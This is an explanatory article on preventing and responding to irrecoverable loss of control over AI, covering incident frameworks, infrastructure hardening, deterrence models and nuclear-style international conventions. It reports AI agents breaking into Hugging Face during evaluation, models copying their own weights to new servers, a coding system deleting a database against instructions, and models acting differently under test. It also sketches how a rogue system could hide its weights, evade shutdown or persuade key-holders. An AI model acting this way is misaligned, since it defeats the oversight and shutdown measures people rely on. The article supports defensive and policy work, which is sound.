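# International coordination against irrecoverable loss of control over AI

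## Irrecoverable loss of control and the measures against it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The loss is irrecoverable if they cannot regain control at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the early decades of computing. Most research since then has aimed at prevention, chiefly through alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A newer and much smaller body of work examines how people might stop a system that has already escaped their control, and what they would need to have built beforehand to do so.

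### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI system is built around a model, a neural network with an enormous number of connections between simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a very large set of examples. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning processing power and the specialised chips that supply it. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough of the right chips can run the model in any country.

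Many leading developers keep their models' weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can retrieve the copies already stored elsewhere. The developer can't force later fixes on people who hold copies, and users can remove the safeguards. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were roughly a year behind the best of those with private weights. Private weights can also be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case by December 2025.

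### Extremely costly or impossible

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". In the summary and glossary of the same report, they use the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which is looser because a path may exist without being clear to anyone at the time.

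The stricter wording is more useful to a government, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on it. If recovery is extremely costly but possible, officials need a response plan, people authorised to carry it out, and some idea of what damage is worth accepting. But if recovery is impossible, only measures in place before the incident begins can help. An irrecoverable loss of control need not kill everyone. Gruetzemacher expects the outcomes to range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and to last indefinitely.

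Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Systems had shown the relevant abilities only partially, and mostly in laboratories. In one experiment, researchers gave a model code and weights that they presented as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

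That judgement is now a year old. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The incident is the subject of *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts brought together by the United Nations. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

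The Panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its definition does not require that control be difficult to regain. An incident that engineers ended the same day could meet the Panel's definition but fall well short of the Safety Report's, so a claim that loss of control "has happened" is unclear unless the speaker specifies a definition.

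Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to clear up this confusion by distinguishing degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. "Deviation" covers failures that are cheap to stop and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Their examples include a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the study, argues that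 lumping the degrees together encourages people to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

Apollo's bounded degree matches Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" category fairly well. The strict degree is narrower than "impossible", because humanity could survive an irrecoverable loss. Stix and colleagues meant to rate each scenario separately on severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same dollar estimate for both. Their chart therefore has no place for an event that does modest damage at first but cannot be reversed. They do acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost.

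### Responding to an incident

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, published his framework in May 2026. It begins by dividing recoverable incidents into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works to undermine human control. It might have just copied itself out of its developer's servers, or be running as a swarm of self-replicating agents on cloud services and home computers. In an accidental incident, people lose control without any system working against them, either because many AI systems interact faster than people can follow, as in a stock-market flash crash, or because a society has depended on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to do without it.

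Gruetzemacher proposes an escalation ladder against adversaries and circuit breakers against accidents. On the ladder, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy, officials authorise progressively harsher steps, each at a higher level of government, and keep every step in force until they are confident that the threat has gone. Circuit breakers are automatic cut-offs that trip when a preset limit is passed and that operators can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading in a steep fall, power grids disconnect when their frequency drifts too far, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. A circuit breaker for AI should also fail safe, so that tampering with it causes disconnection. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas the ladder requires the kind of legal authority that states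 reserve for national security.

The two types of response are not cleanly separated, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the distinction is underdeveloped. Circuit breakers suit fast-moving failures, but it is hard to see what limit would trip one during a decades-long decline in human competence. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of slow dependence "passive" loss of control and exclude it from their main analysis. Gruetzemacher borrows their definition but includes the slow cases.

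Containment, the stopping of an ongoing incident, works in his framework by attacking what an AI system needs in order to keep running. He names five kinds of infrastructure, listed roughly from the least to the most damaging to switch off:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production facilities
- power generation and distribution

An advanced AI system would need all five to function on a global scale, though some of them alone could sustain it in one region. This approach is appealing because nobody has to understand or outwit the system, but everyone else depends on the same infrastructure.

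The severity classes follow from that drawback. Gruetzemacher ranks incidents by how much infrastructure it is worth disrupting to stop them.

| Class | Extent of disruption | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off test environments, points where a person must approve |
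| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Under his proportionality rule, the harm that justifies moving up to a given class of containment should be about as large as the harm the containment would do. Class 2 would shut off power on a scale that disrupts food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people, so he would reserve it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control for good. He also expects the step from Class 0 to Class 1 to be abrupt, because an AI system that has got beyond one data centre has probably got beyond three.

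Class 1 measures work only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, but a capable adversary may have moved to consumer devices beyond their reach. Class 2 measures, the most drastic, require officials to be extremely sure that the incident is real. Gruetzemacher doubts that such certainty would come quickly, and he leaves both detection and incident confirmation outside his framework. A false alarm at this level would itself be a catastrophe, so he considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, even though his scheme includes international circuit breakers in that class.

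Containment only stops the damage from growing. The next step is threat neutralization, which means eliminating the AI system before anyone relaxes the containment measures. If officials restore the networks too early, the damage can start growing again. After an accident, neutralization may only require disabling the mechanism that a group of agents used to coordinate. After an adversarial incident, it could be very hard. Gruetzemacher gives the example of a system that has split its weights into pieces and hidden them on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that restrictions are easing, it reassembles the model and restarts it.

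Gruetzemacher mentions several remedies, including "hunter/killer" AI systems that would track down the rogue one, which the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer proposed. These systems remain hypothetical, and they might need to be as unconstrained as the AI they pursue. The surest method is to leave the containment measures in place or replace the affected computers and networks, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would accept the expense unless the damage was already close to existential.

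Recovery is the last step. It can begin once containment has succeeded, but it will go much better if neutralization is complete. It has to repair the damage from both the incident and the response, and the damage from the response grows every day that networks or electricity stay off. In Gruetzemacher's view, even a recovery that quickly restored electricity would be inadequate if it left power in very few hands or closed off future choices.

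### Two kinds of resilience

All of this depends on the incident being recoverable. Resilience measures are preparations that make recovery possible, and Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds with quite different purposes.

One kind of measure keeps scenarios out of the "impossible" category. It involves listing the ways an AI system could put itself permanently beyond human control, identifying the conditions that must hold for people to be able to regain control, and engineering those conditions into the physical world. The guiding idea, which comes from work at RAND, is that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. With the reliable routes closed, an AI system would have to use uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it, where it may fail or be detected.

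Gruetzemacher gives two examples of hardening, which means making infrastructure difficult for an AI system to seize or keep. In the first, every autonomous robot would need periodic cryptographic authorization from facilities under human control and would stop working without it. The authorization could be a digital permit with an expiry date and a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot's hardware or firmware (the low-level code built into its components) would check the signature, so an AI system that had taken over the robot's ordinary software could not switch off the check. To keep a captured robot army running, the AI system would have to steal the key, or deceive or pressure the people who guard it.

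In the other example, all large power plants and distribution systems would keep a means of rapid physical shutdown that humans control and no cyberattack alone could bypass. Two people would have to authenticate themselves in person to restart them. Staff could then shut down a power station even if an AI system controlled every computer in it.

These are sketches, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Both need far more technical detail and assume that security methods that are sound today would hold against a superintelligent attacker. Listing all the necessary conditions would take a large, continuing effort by experts, and he does not know which organisation could run it. He would also regulate equipment that an AI system could turn into a weapon, such as machines for making engineered pathogens, though he expects more political resistance to this.

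The other kind of resilience helps the population survive containment. It resembles ordinary disaster planning and includes food supplies that can withstand the collapse of digital logistics, stocks of medicines, backup power, and governments that can keep functioning during a shutdown. Knowing that the population can get through a shutdown also makes leaders more likely to act, since a leader who believes that shutting down the grid will starve the country will hesitate, possibly for too long. Gruetzemacher suggests that visible preparation might even deter an AI system that was considering a takeover, because it would make the threat of a shutdown credible. That argument applies only to adversarial systems that plan far enough ahead to take the threat into account.

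There is little sign that governments are ready. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings, and it is unclear whether US emergency plans could cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Still, Gruetzemacher regards resilience as the most tractable way to reduce the danger. It does not require slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which may not be possible in time.

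### The limits of one country's measures

If one country requires the authorization check for robots and its neighbour does not, an AI system can use the neighbour's robots. Much the same is true of data centres, and an open-weight model may already be on computers in most of the world.

Near the end of his paper, Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many measures against irrecoverable scenarios "may have a limited effect if not implemented widely at a global scale". If an AI system caused a major incident after spreading across borders, he writes, a country acting alone could not manage it effectively without violating other countries' sovereignty. He calls the lack of any discussion of international coordination one of the framework's most significant limitations. The gap is wide because parts of the framework presuppose such coordination. Class 1 includes a coordinated international response,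 and the global circuit breakers depend on protocols that governments would have to negotiate in advance.

Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on national interest. A strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect all of them, so every government has a stake in what the others allow. Authors disagree about what governments should do. Some would have each government start with domestic measures regardless of what others do, while others would put common standards and emergency procedures first. A third group wants a treaty that limits AI development itself, and a fourth would rely on deterrence and a technological lead over rivals. These positions can be combined, and their supporters disagree largely about how much protection a country can secure by itself and how much it can realistically obtain from its rivals.

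## The case for starting at home

Some authors argue that governments should start preparing within their own borders now, whatever other countries do, largely because domestic measures are feasible. Gruetzemacher considers measures such as manual shutdown switches at power stations tractable because they require neither a pause in AI development nor a solution to alignment.

A government already has authority over the power companies, data centres and AI developers in its territory. Gruetzemacher argues that, without major new regulation, only developers are likely to stop an adversarial AI system before it gets beyond a single facility. He wants each developer to adopt an incident plan, with circuit breakers in its own systems and rules for reporting worrying behaviour. This is an unusually useful domestic measure for the few governments that host leading developers.

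Much of the money would be well spent even if no AI system ever escaped. Backup power helps in a storm, and food reserves help when harvests fail or a cyberattack stops deliveries. Policy researchers call such investments "no-regret". RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a short account of research at the US policy institute, asks which no-regret investments could benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materialises, and adds that people must develop plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress and outside experts discussed no-regret steps for the US government, including preparations for a loss of control.

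The no-regret argument is strongest for the measures that have the least to do with AI. A water utility that prepares for criminal hackers is safer from them, but may still be vulnerable to an AI system that can attack thousands of sites at once. Gruetzemacher therefore considers it unacceptable to design these protections only against human attackers. Conversely, a hardware check that disables captured robots does not help in a flood. A government could spend heavily on general preparedness and still omit the measures that would make it possible to regain control of AI.

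It would help to know what is missing from governments' handling of the risk. *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* (2026), by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examines the gaps in the UK's approach.

### Resilience without the takeover scenario

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, favour resilience even though they doubt that superintelligent AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope of compromise between the policies that different experts prefer, because experts disagree so deeply about the future of AI. They recommend measures that would help in many futures, such as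 incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better software security.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in a few hands. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and that relying on a few companies would create single points of failure. They would rather place defences where the harm would occur. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links.

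Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on society having time to adapt. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat slow adaptation as one possibility but cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations also has much less reason to support the emergency shutdown of a national grid. Their views support the home-first position on general preparedness, but probably not its most drastic measures.

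In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) appeals to national self-interest. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some serious accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems of this kind. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

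If AI accidents will keep happening, a country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the damage, added up over many years. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year and loses 6 to AI incidents. Another adopts the same technology two years later but is better prepared, so it also gains 10 a year but loses only 3. By the end of the fifth year, the late starter will be ahead, with 21 units to 20. Jackson's scenarios are more detailed, but this is the core of his claim that resilience could let a country that lost the race to advanced AI overtake the winner.

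The argument gives a finance ministry a reason to act without any promise from a rival, but it applies less to irrecoverable loss of control. Jackson focuses mainly on futures between abundance and catastrophe, where incidents are frequent and expensive but survivable. A country could do very well in those futures without any means of shutting down a hostile AI system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer to addressing the extreme cases. It proposes that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to human-level AI, without trying to win the race or slow it.

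### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Keeping control recoverable takes defences that work against an opponent more intelligent than their designers. The idea of basing these defences on physical and mathematical limits comes from two RAND studies published in 2025. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon set out a preliminary framework for finding limits that would constrain any AI system. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask how engineers could build on those limits, drawing on computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

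Most encryption relies on complexity. A 128-bit secret key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Greater intelligence would help an attacker only if a shortcut exists.

Information theory can sometimes rule out a shortcut. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine it with the message and never use it again. To an interceptor without the key, every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the scrambled text, so no amount of computing can reveal which one was sent. Physical limits are more familiar. A signal can't travel along an unplugged cable, and moving heavy machinery takes time and energy. Genewein and colleagues agree that superintelligence would face limits of this general kind and would not be omnipotent.

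Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering to turn such limits into defences. Primitives are the physical or mathematical facts a defence is built on, and protocols are the rules for combining them. Practices keep the rules usable by people, and a threat model is a description of what the attacker can do. In Gruetzemacher's proposal for robots that stop unless they receive a fresh permit, the primitive is the difficulty of forging a digital signature and the protocol is the permit's expiry date. A sensible practice would be to divide the signing key among several people. In one possible threat model, the attacker controls all the robot's ordinary software but not its firmware.

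Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of a message from Alice to Bob that an AI system called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders add a layer of protection each time. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment against radio signals, adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that the result is perfect, but they hypothesize that such layers would make an attack take more time and resources and give people more chances to notice it.

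AIvan could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider persuasion uncertain, and they would make it harder by requiring several people to act together. If an AI system had a 30% chance of persuading each of four key-holders, and each decided independently, its chance of persuading all four would be less than 1%. Across 500 sites with the same rule, though, it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. On average it would fail more than a hundred times before its first success, and each failure could expose it. This is what Vermeer and Heitzenrater mean by forcing an AI system onto routes where it may fail or be noticed.

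The calculation depends heavily on independence. One convincing fake emergency might persuade all four key-holders together, and then the extra people add very little.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the section on persuasion the stronger part of the report. It objects that many of the safeguards the report considers promising have already failed against people. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached computers without an internet connection at an Iranian nuclear site. The commentary also doubts that engineers could evaluate and improve defences fast enough if AI capabilities rose quickly, or that anyone could protect everything an AI system might turn into a weapon, from water supplies to self-driving cars. A system that invented a new kind of weapon might bypass the defences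 entirely.

Yet defences at the point of attack have a large advantage, according to the same commentary. They work the same way whoever built the AI system and wherever it runs. They would apply to a stolen model, an open-weight model modified by a careless user, or a system directed by a hostile government. For a country that can't control what others develop, this is probably the best technical reason to start at home.

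### Deterring an AI system

Gruetzemacher suggests that preparation might deter an AI system, but this depends on how the system would weigh its chances of success. Hardening lowers those chances by removing the easiest routes, and food and power reserves lower them by making leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

A simple expected-value model makes the assumptions visible. Let S be the value that the system places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one and W the value of not trying. If p is its estimated chance of success, it will make the attempt only when

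p > (W − F) / (S − F).

If success is worth 100 to the system (S), failure 0 (F) and not trying 20 (W), trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success (p) is above 20%. Resilience works by pushing p below that threshold. But if the system expects its developer to replace it next month, not trying may be worth only 2, and a chance just above 2% would be enough. Gruetzemacher himself notes that systems expecting replacement may take significant risks.

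For deterrence to work, the system must plan ahead, care about what happens after the attempt, have something to lose, know about the preparations and believe that people would carry out the threat. Publishing enough detail to convince the system may also help it plan around the defences. Even a well-informed and cautious system might wait until people depended on it more. Deterrence would then have delayed the attempt, which is useful only if people use the time. Gruetzemacher supports the claim with reasoning but no experiment, so a government should probably treat deterrence as a possible bonus and justify its spending on other grounds.

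### Recent attacks on networks and cryptography

Much of today's infrastructure relies on software for protection, and AI systems have become far better at breaking into software. The UK AI Security Institute measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

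Eight months later the institute reported on a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The two OpenAI models compromised the simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Its designers had hardened the network and not planted any way in, and both models did original security research to get through. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

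Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no active defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had acknowledged earlier in the year that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The result is weak evidence about detection, on which Vermeer and Heitzenrater place much of their hope. It is stronger evidence against the idea that hardened software makes attacks expensive, because at $168 a run an attacker could afford thousands of attempts.

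These models still can't break some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

Cryptography is a better test of the mathematical limits, and AI has made progress there too. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸,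 a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

No website or bank had to change anything, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The attack does not work against the other candidate standards. It is still exponential, meaning that the computation it needs multiplies as keys grow, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. That attack is completely impractical and does not break the full cipher.

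In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, distinguishes symmetric ciphers from public-key encryption. Symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides hold the same key, are deliberately messy, and he doubts that more intelligence of the present kind will untangle them. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely, but it rests on a handful of neatly structured mathematical problems that too few people have studied. Green sees plenty of room for AI to make progress on those problems. The HAWK attack troubles him because it needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

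AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI has a real chance of showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and from six to 12 full-strength ones. The theory behind computational limits is also less settled than it may look. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the running time of any method for solving certain logic problems must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A refutation would not by itself break a cipher, since the conjecture concerns the hardest cases and ciphers rely on typical ones. But a defence that rests on an unproved conjecture is less secure than a one-time pad, whose secrecy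 has been proved.

The outlook for the robot permits is better than the HAWK result might suggest, because digital signatures do not need the structured problems that worry Green. Engineers can build them from hash functions, scrambling operations that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the United States has already standardised one such scheme. These signatures would remain possible even if all public-key encryption failed. Maintenance may be the harder problem, since a check built into hardware or firmware is difficult to replace if someone finds a flaw in it.

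A physical disconnect avoids these difficulties. A software flaw can't close a circuit breaker that a worker has opened by hand, and an advance in mathematics can't send a signal along an unplugged cable. An isolated computer has to keep harmful code out for years, including code on a memory stick that an employee brings in. A disconnect only has to work once, when someone decides to use it, so Stuxnet is a weaker counterexample than it seems.

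The disconnect has to be physical, and in modern plants it may not be, because operators often open valves and breakers through a computer. A data centre with its own generators will keep running when the grid goes down, so it needs a separate switch. The staff must also learn that something is wrong, perhaps from instruments that the AI system controls, and be willing to cut the power. The December test did not cover any of this. A disconnect also stops only the equipment on its own circuit, so an AI system with copies on servers abroad would keep running there.

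## The case for common standards, monitoring and emergency procedures

A government that cuts the power to a rogue AI system at home still needs to know whether copies are running abroad, and it needs to be able to reach an official there. Several research groups therefore want governments to agree in advance on definitions, warnings and emergency procedures. Governments can do this without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. Two countries competing to build the most capable model would both want to know if a model had copied itself onto their servers. Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue in their *Q&A* on loss of control that early warning gives no country an advantage over another, because every nation has a stake in keeping critical decisions under human control.

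There is some sign of common ground. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards updated its AI safety framework in 2025 to make preventing loss of control a governance principle and to call for more consensus on tackling the risk together. It is less clear whether China and the United States could open an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

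Some of the work does not need a treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that international organisations can adopt crisis protocols under their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. A United Nations office for digital technology could draw up protocols for cross-border AI incidents.

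Preparations for a loss of control have large gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing the risk or responding to it. Experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and users can change open-weight models without anyone monitoring the changes.

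Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the companies' safety frameworks. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, particularly if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Their recommendations include a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, regular exercises and better tracking of compute.

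### What each mechanism would do

A technical standard would define hardening precisely enough for manufacturers to build it and laboratories to test it. Engineers from several countries would draft the standard, and each government would then write it into its own laws or purchasing rules. For robots that stop without a fresh permit, the standard would have to specify the permit's format, how long it lasts and what the robot does when it expires. For a power station's disconnect, the most important requirement might be that no computer command can close the breaker after staff have opened it. Manufacturers sell robots and switchgear across borders, so if a few large markets adopt the standard, it may be cheaper to build every unit that way. Countries that never passed a law would then get some protection too.

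Drafting such rules would require people who understand both power engineering and AI. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, tries to bring them together. Its staff work on infrastructure resilience, international technology governance and computer science.

Governments would also need a common severity scale, so that a warning means the same thing to the sender and the receiver. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes one. Its Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. At Level 3, incidents follow a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment by the system, or measurable harm. At Level 5, the control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work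 and few options for containment remain.

The lower levels of this scale depend mostly on the number of incidents, which suits ordinary faults. But a single escape by a very capable model might be the only warning anyone gets, and counting incidents alone would put it at Level 2. Gruetzemacher's classes depend instead on how much disruption is worth accepting to stop an incident. Officials may not know that for days, and a duty officer has to decide much sooner whom to alert. Agreement on which AI risks are unacceptable may come first. The Future Society (2026) reports that closed-door sessions at a meeting in Athens worked towards a shared understanding of them.

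Incident reporting has two steps. A developer, which usually holds nearly all the evidence, tells its own government, and that government tells others. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider making the first step mandatory, and that they protect employees who report a danger when their company does not. The second step requires an office that can act on the reports it receives. CNAS (2025), a US national security think tank, argues that the US government still needs to build its capacity to detect AI risks and contain incidents, and that the national AI Action Plan leaves open who has the authority to do so. Foreign officials might therefore not know which US department to contact.

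Shared monitoring would give governments context for these reports. Their AI institutes would pool capability test results, to estimate what an escaped model could do, and records of large computing clusters, to identify where it could run. The test results are comparable only if all the institutes run the tests the same way. A warning system can work with some gaps in the records, but a treaty limiting AI development would need verification by inspectors or technical means.

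Joint exercises are comparatively cheap. RAND (2025) has run exercises simulating a US government response to an AI crisis. In an international version, officials in several capitals would work through the same scenario and quickly learn whether the contact numbers work and whether anyone on duty has the authority to isolate a data centre. Finally, mutual assistance would matter most to countries without a leading AI developer. They might need engineers who know how the escaped model behaves, or replacement equipment for a damaged grid.

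### Nuclear accidents

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing help in nuclear emergencies.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to give notice when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to escape, from a facility or activity under its jurisdiction, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must do so "forthwith", though the convention sets no limit in hours. The state must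 then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep that information up to date. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock. The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The state where the accident happens is usually the first to judge whether these conditions hold. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The list of covered facilities and activities includes reactors, fuel plants and waste sites but not nuclear weapons, though states may choose to report other accidents.

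The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets the terms of emergency help in advance. A state can ask any other party for help and must specify what it needs. The other state must answer promptly but may refuse. Parties tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could lend and on what financial terms. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, gives visiting personnel immunity from prosecution for acts in the course of their duties, and takes on most of the liability for damage they cause, though it can opt out of some of these terms. Both sides must protect confidential information and may use it only for the assistance. Much of this could be copied for AI with little change, and settling immunity and liability beforehand would save days of negotiation during an emergency.

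States have made less use of the conventions than their drafters probably hoped. After the earthquake that damaged the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the IAEA's own seismic safety centre raised the alarm within an hour. IAEA (2011) records that the agency reached Japan's official contact point 95 minutes after the earthquake and posted its first message to other countries 45 minutes later. The first status report came more than 14 hours after the earthquake. Japan supplied information under the article on voluntary notices and never invoked the assistance convention.

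A later review, the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, describes communication difficulties in the early phase. The Japanese regulator's staff did not seem familiar with the reporting arrangements, and two of the most important Japanese bodies in the response were not official contact points. Communication improved after the IAEA's head visited Tokyo and the agency stationed liaison officers there. Japan eventually received offers of help from 163 countries, but it had no prior arrangements for receiving that help. Officials had trouble working out what they needed, took too long to find storage and had too few people to handle the offers. Partly for lack of information, foreign governments gave their citizens in Japan conflicting advice. The review calls for more training, more exercises and up-to-date contact lists.

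Those were failures of preparation by a government that was broadly willing to share information. Information was lacking in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations in at least fourteen European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally found in air. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, put the most likely origin in the southern Urals, in Russia. No country had told the IAEA that it was the source, although ASN believed the convention required the source country to do so. An international commission investigated the release but could not reach a joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

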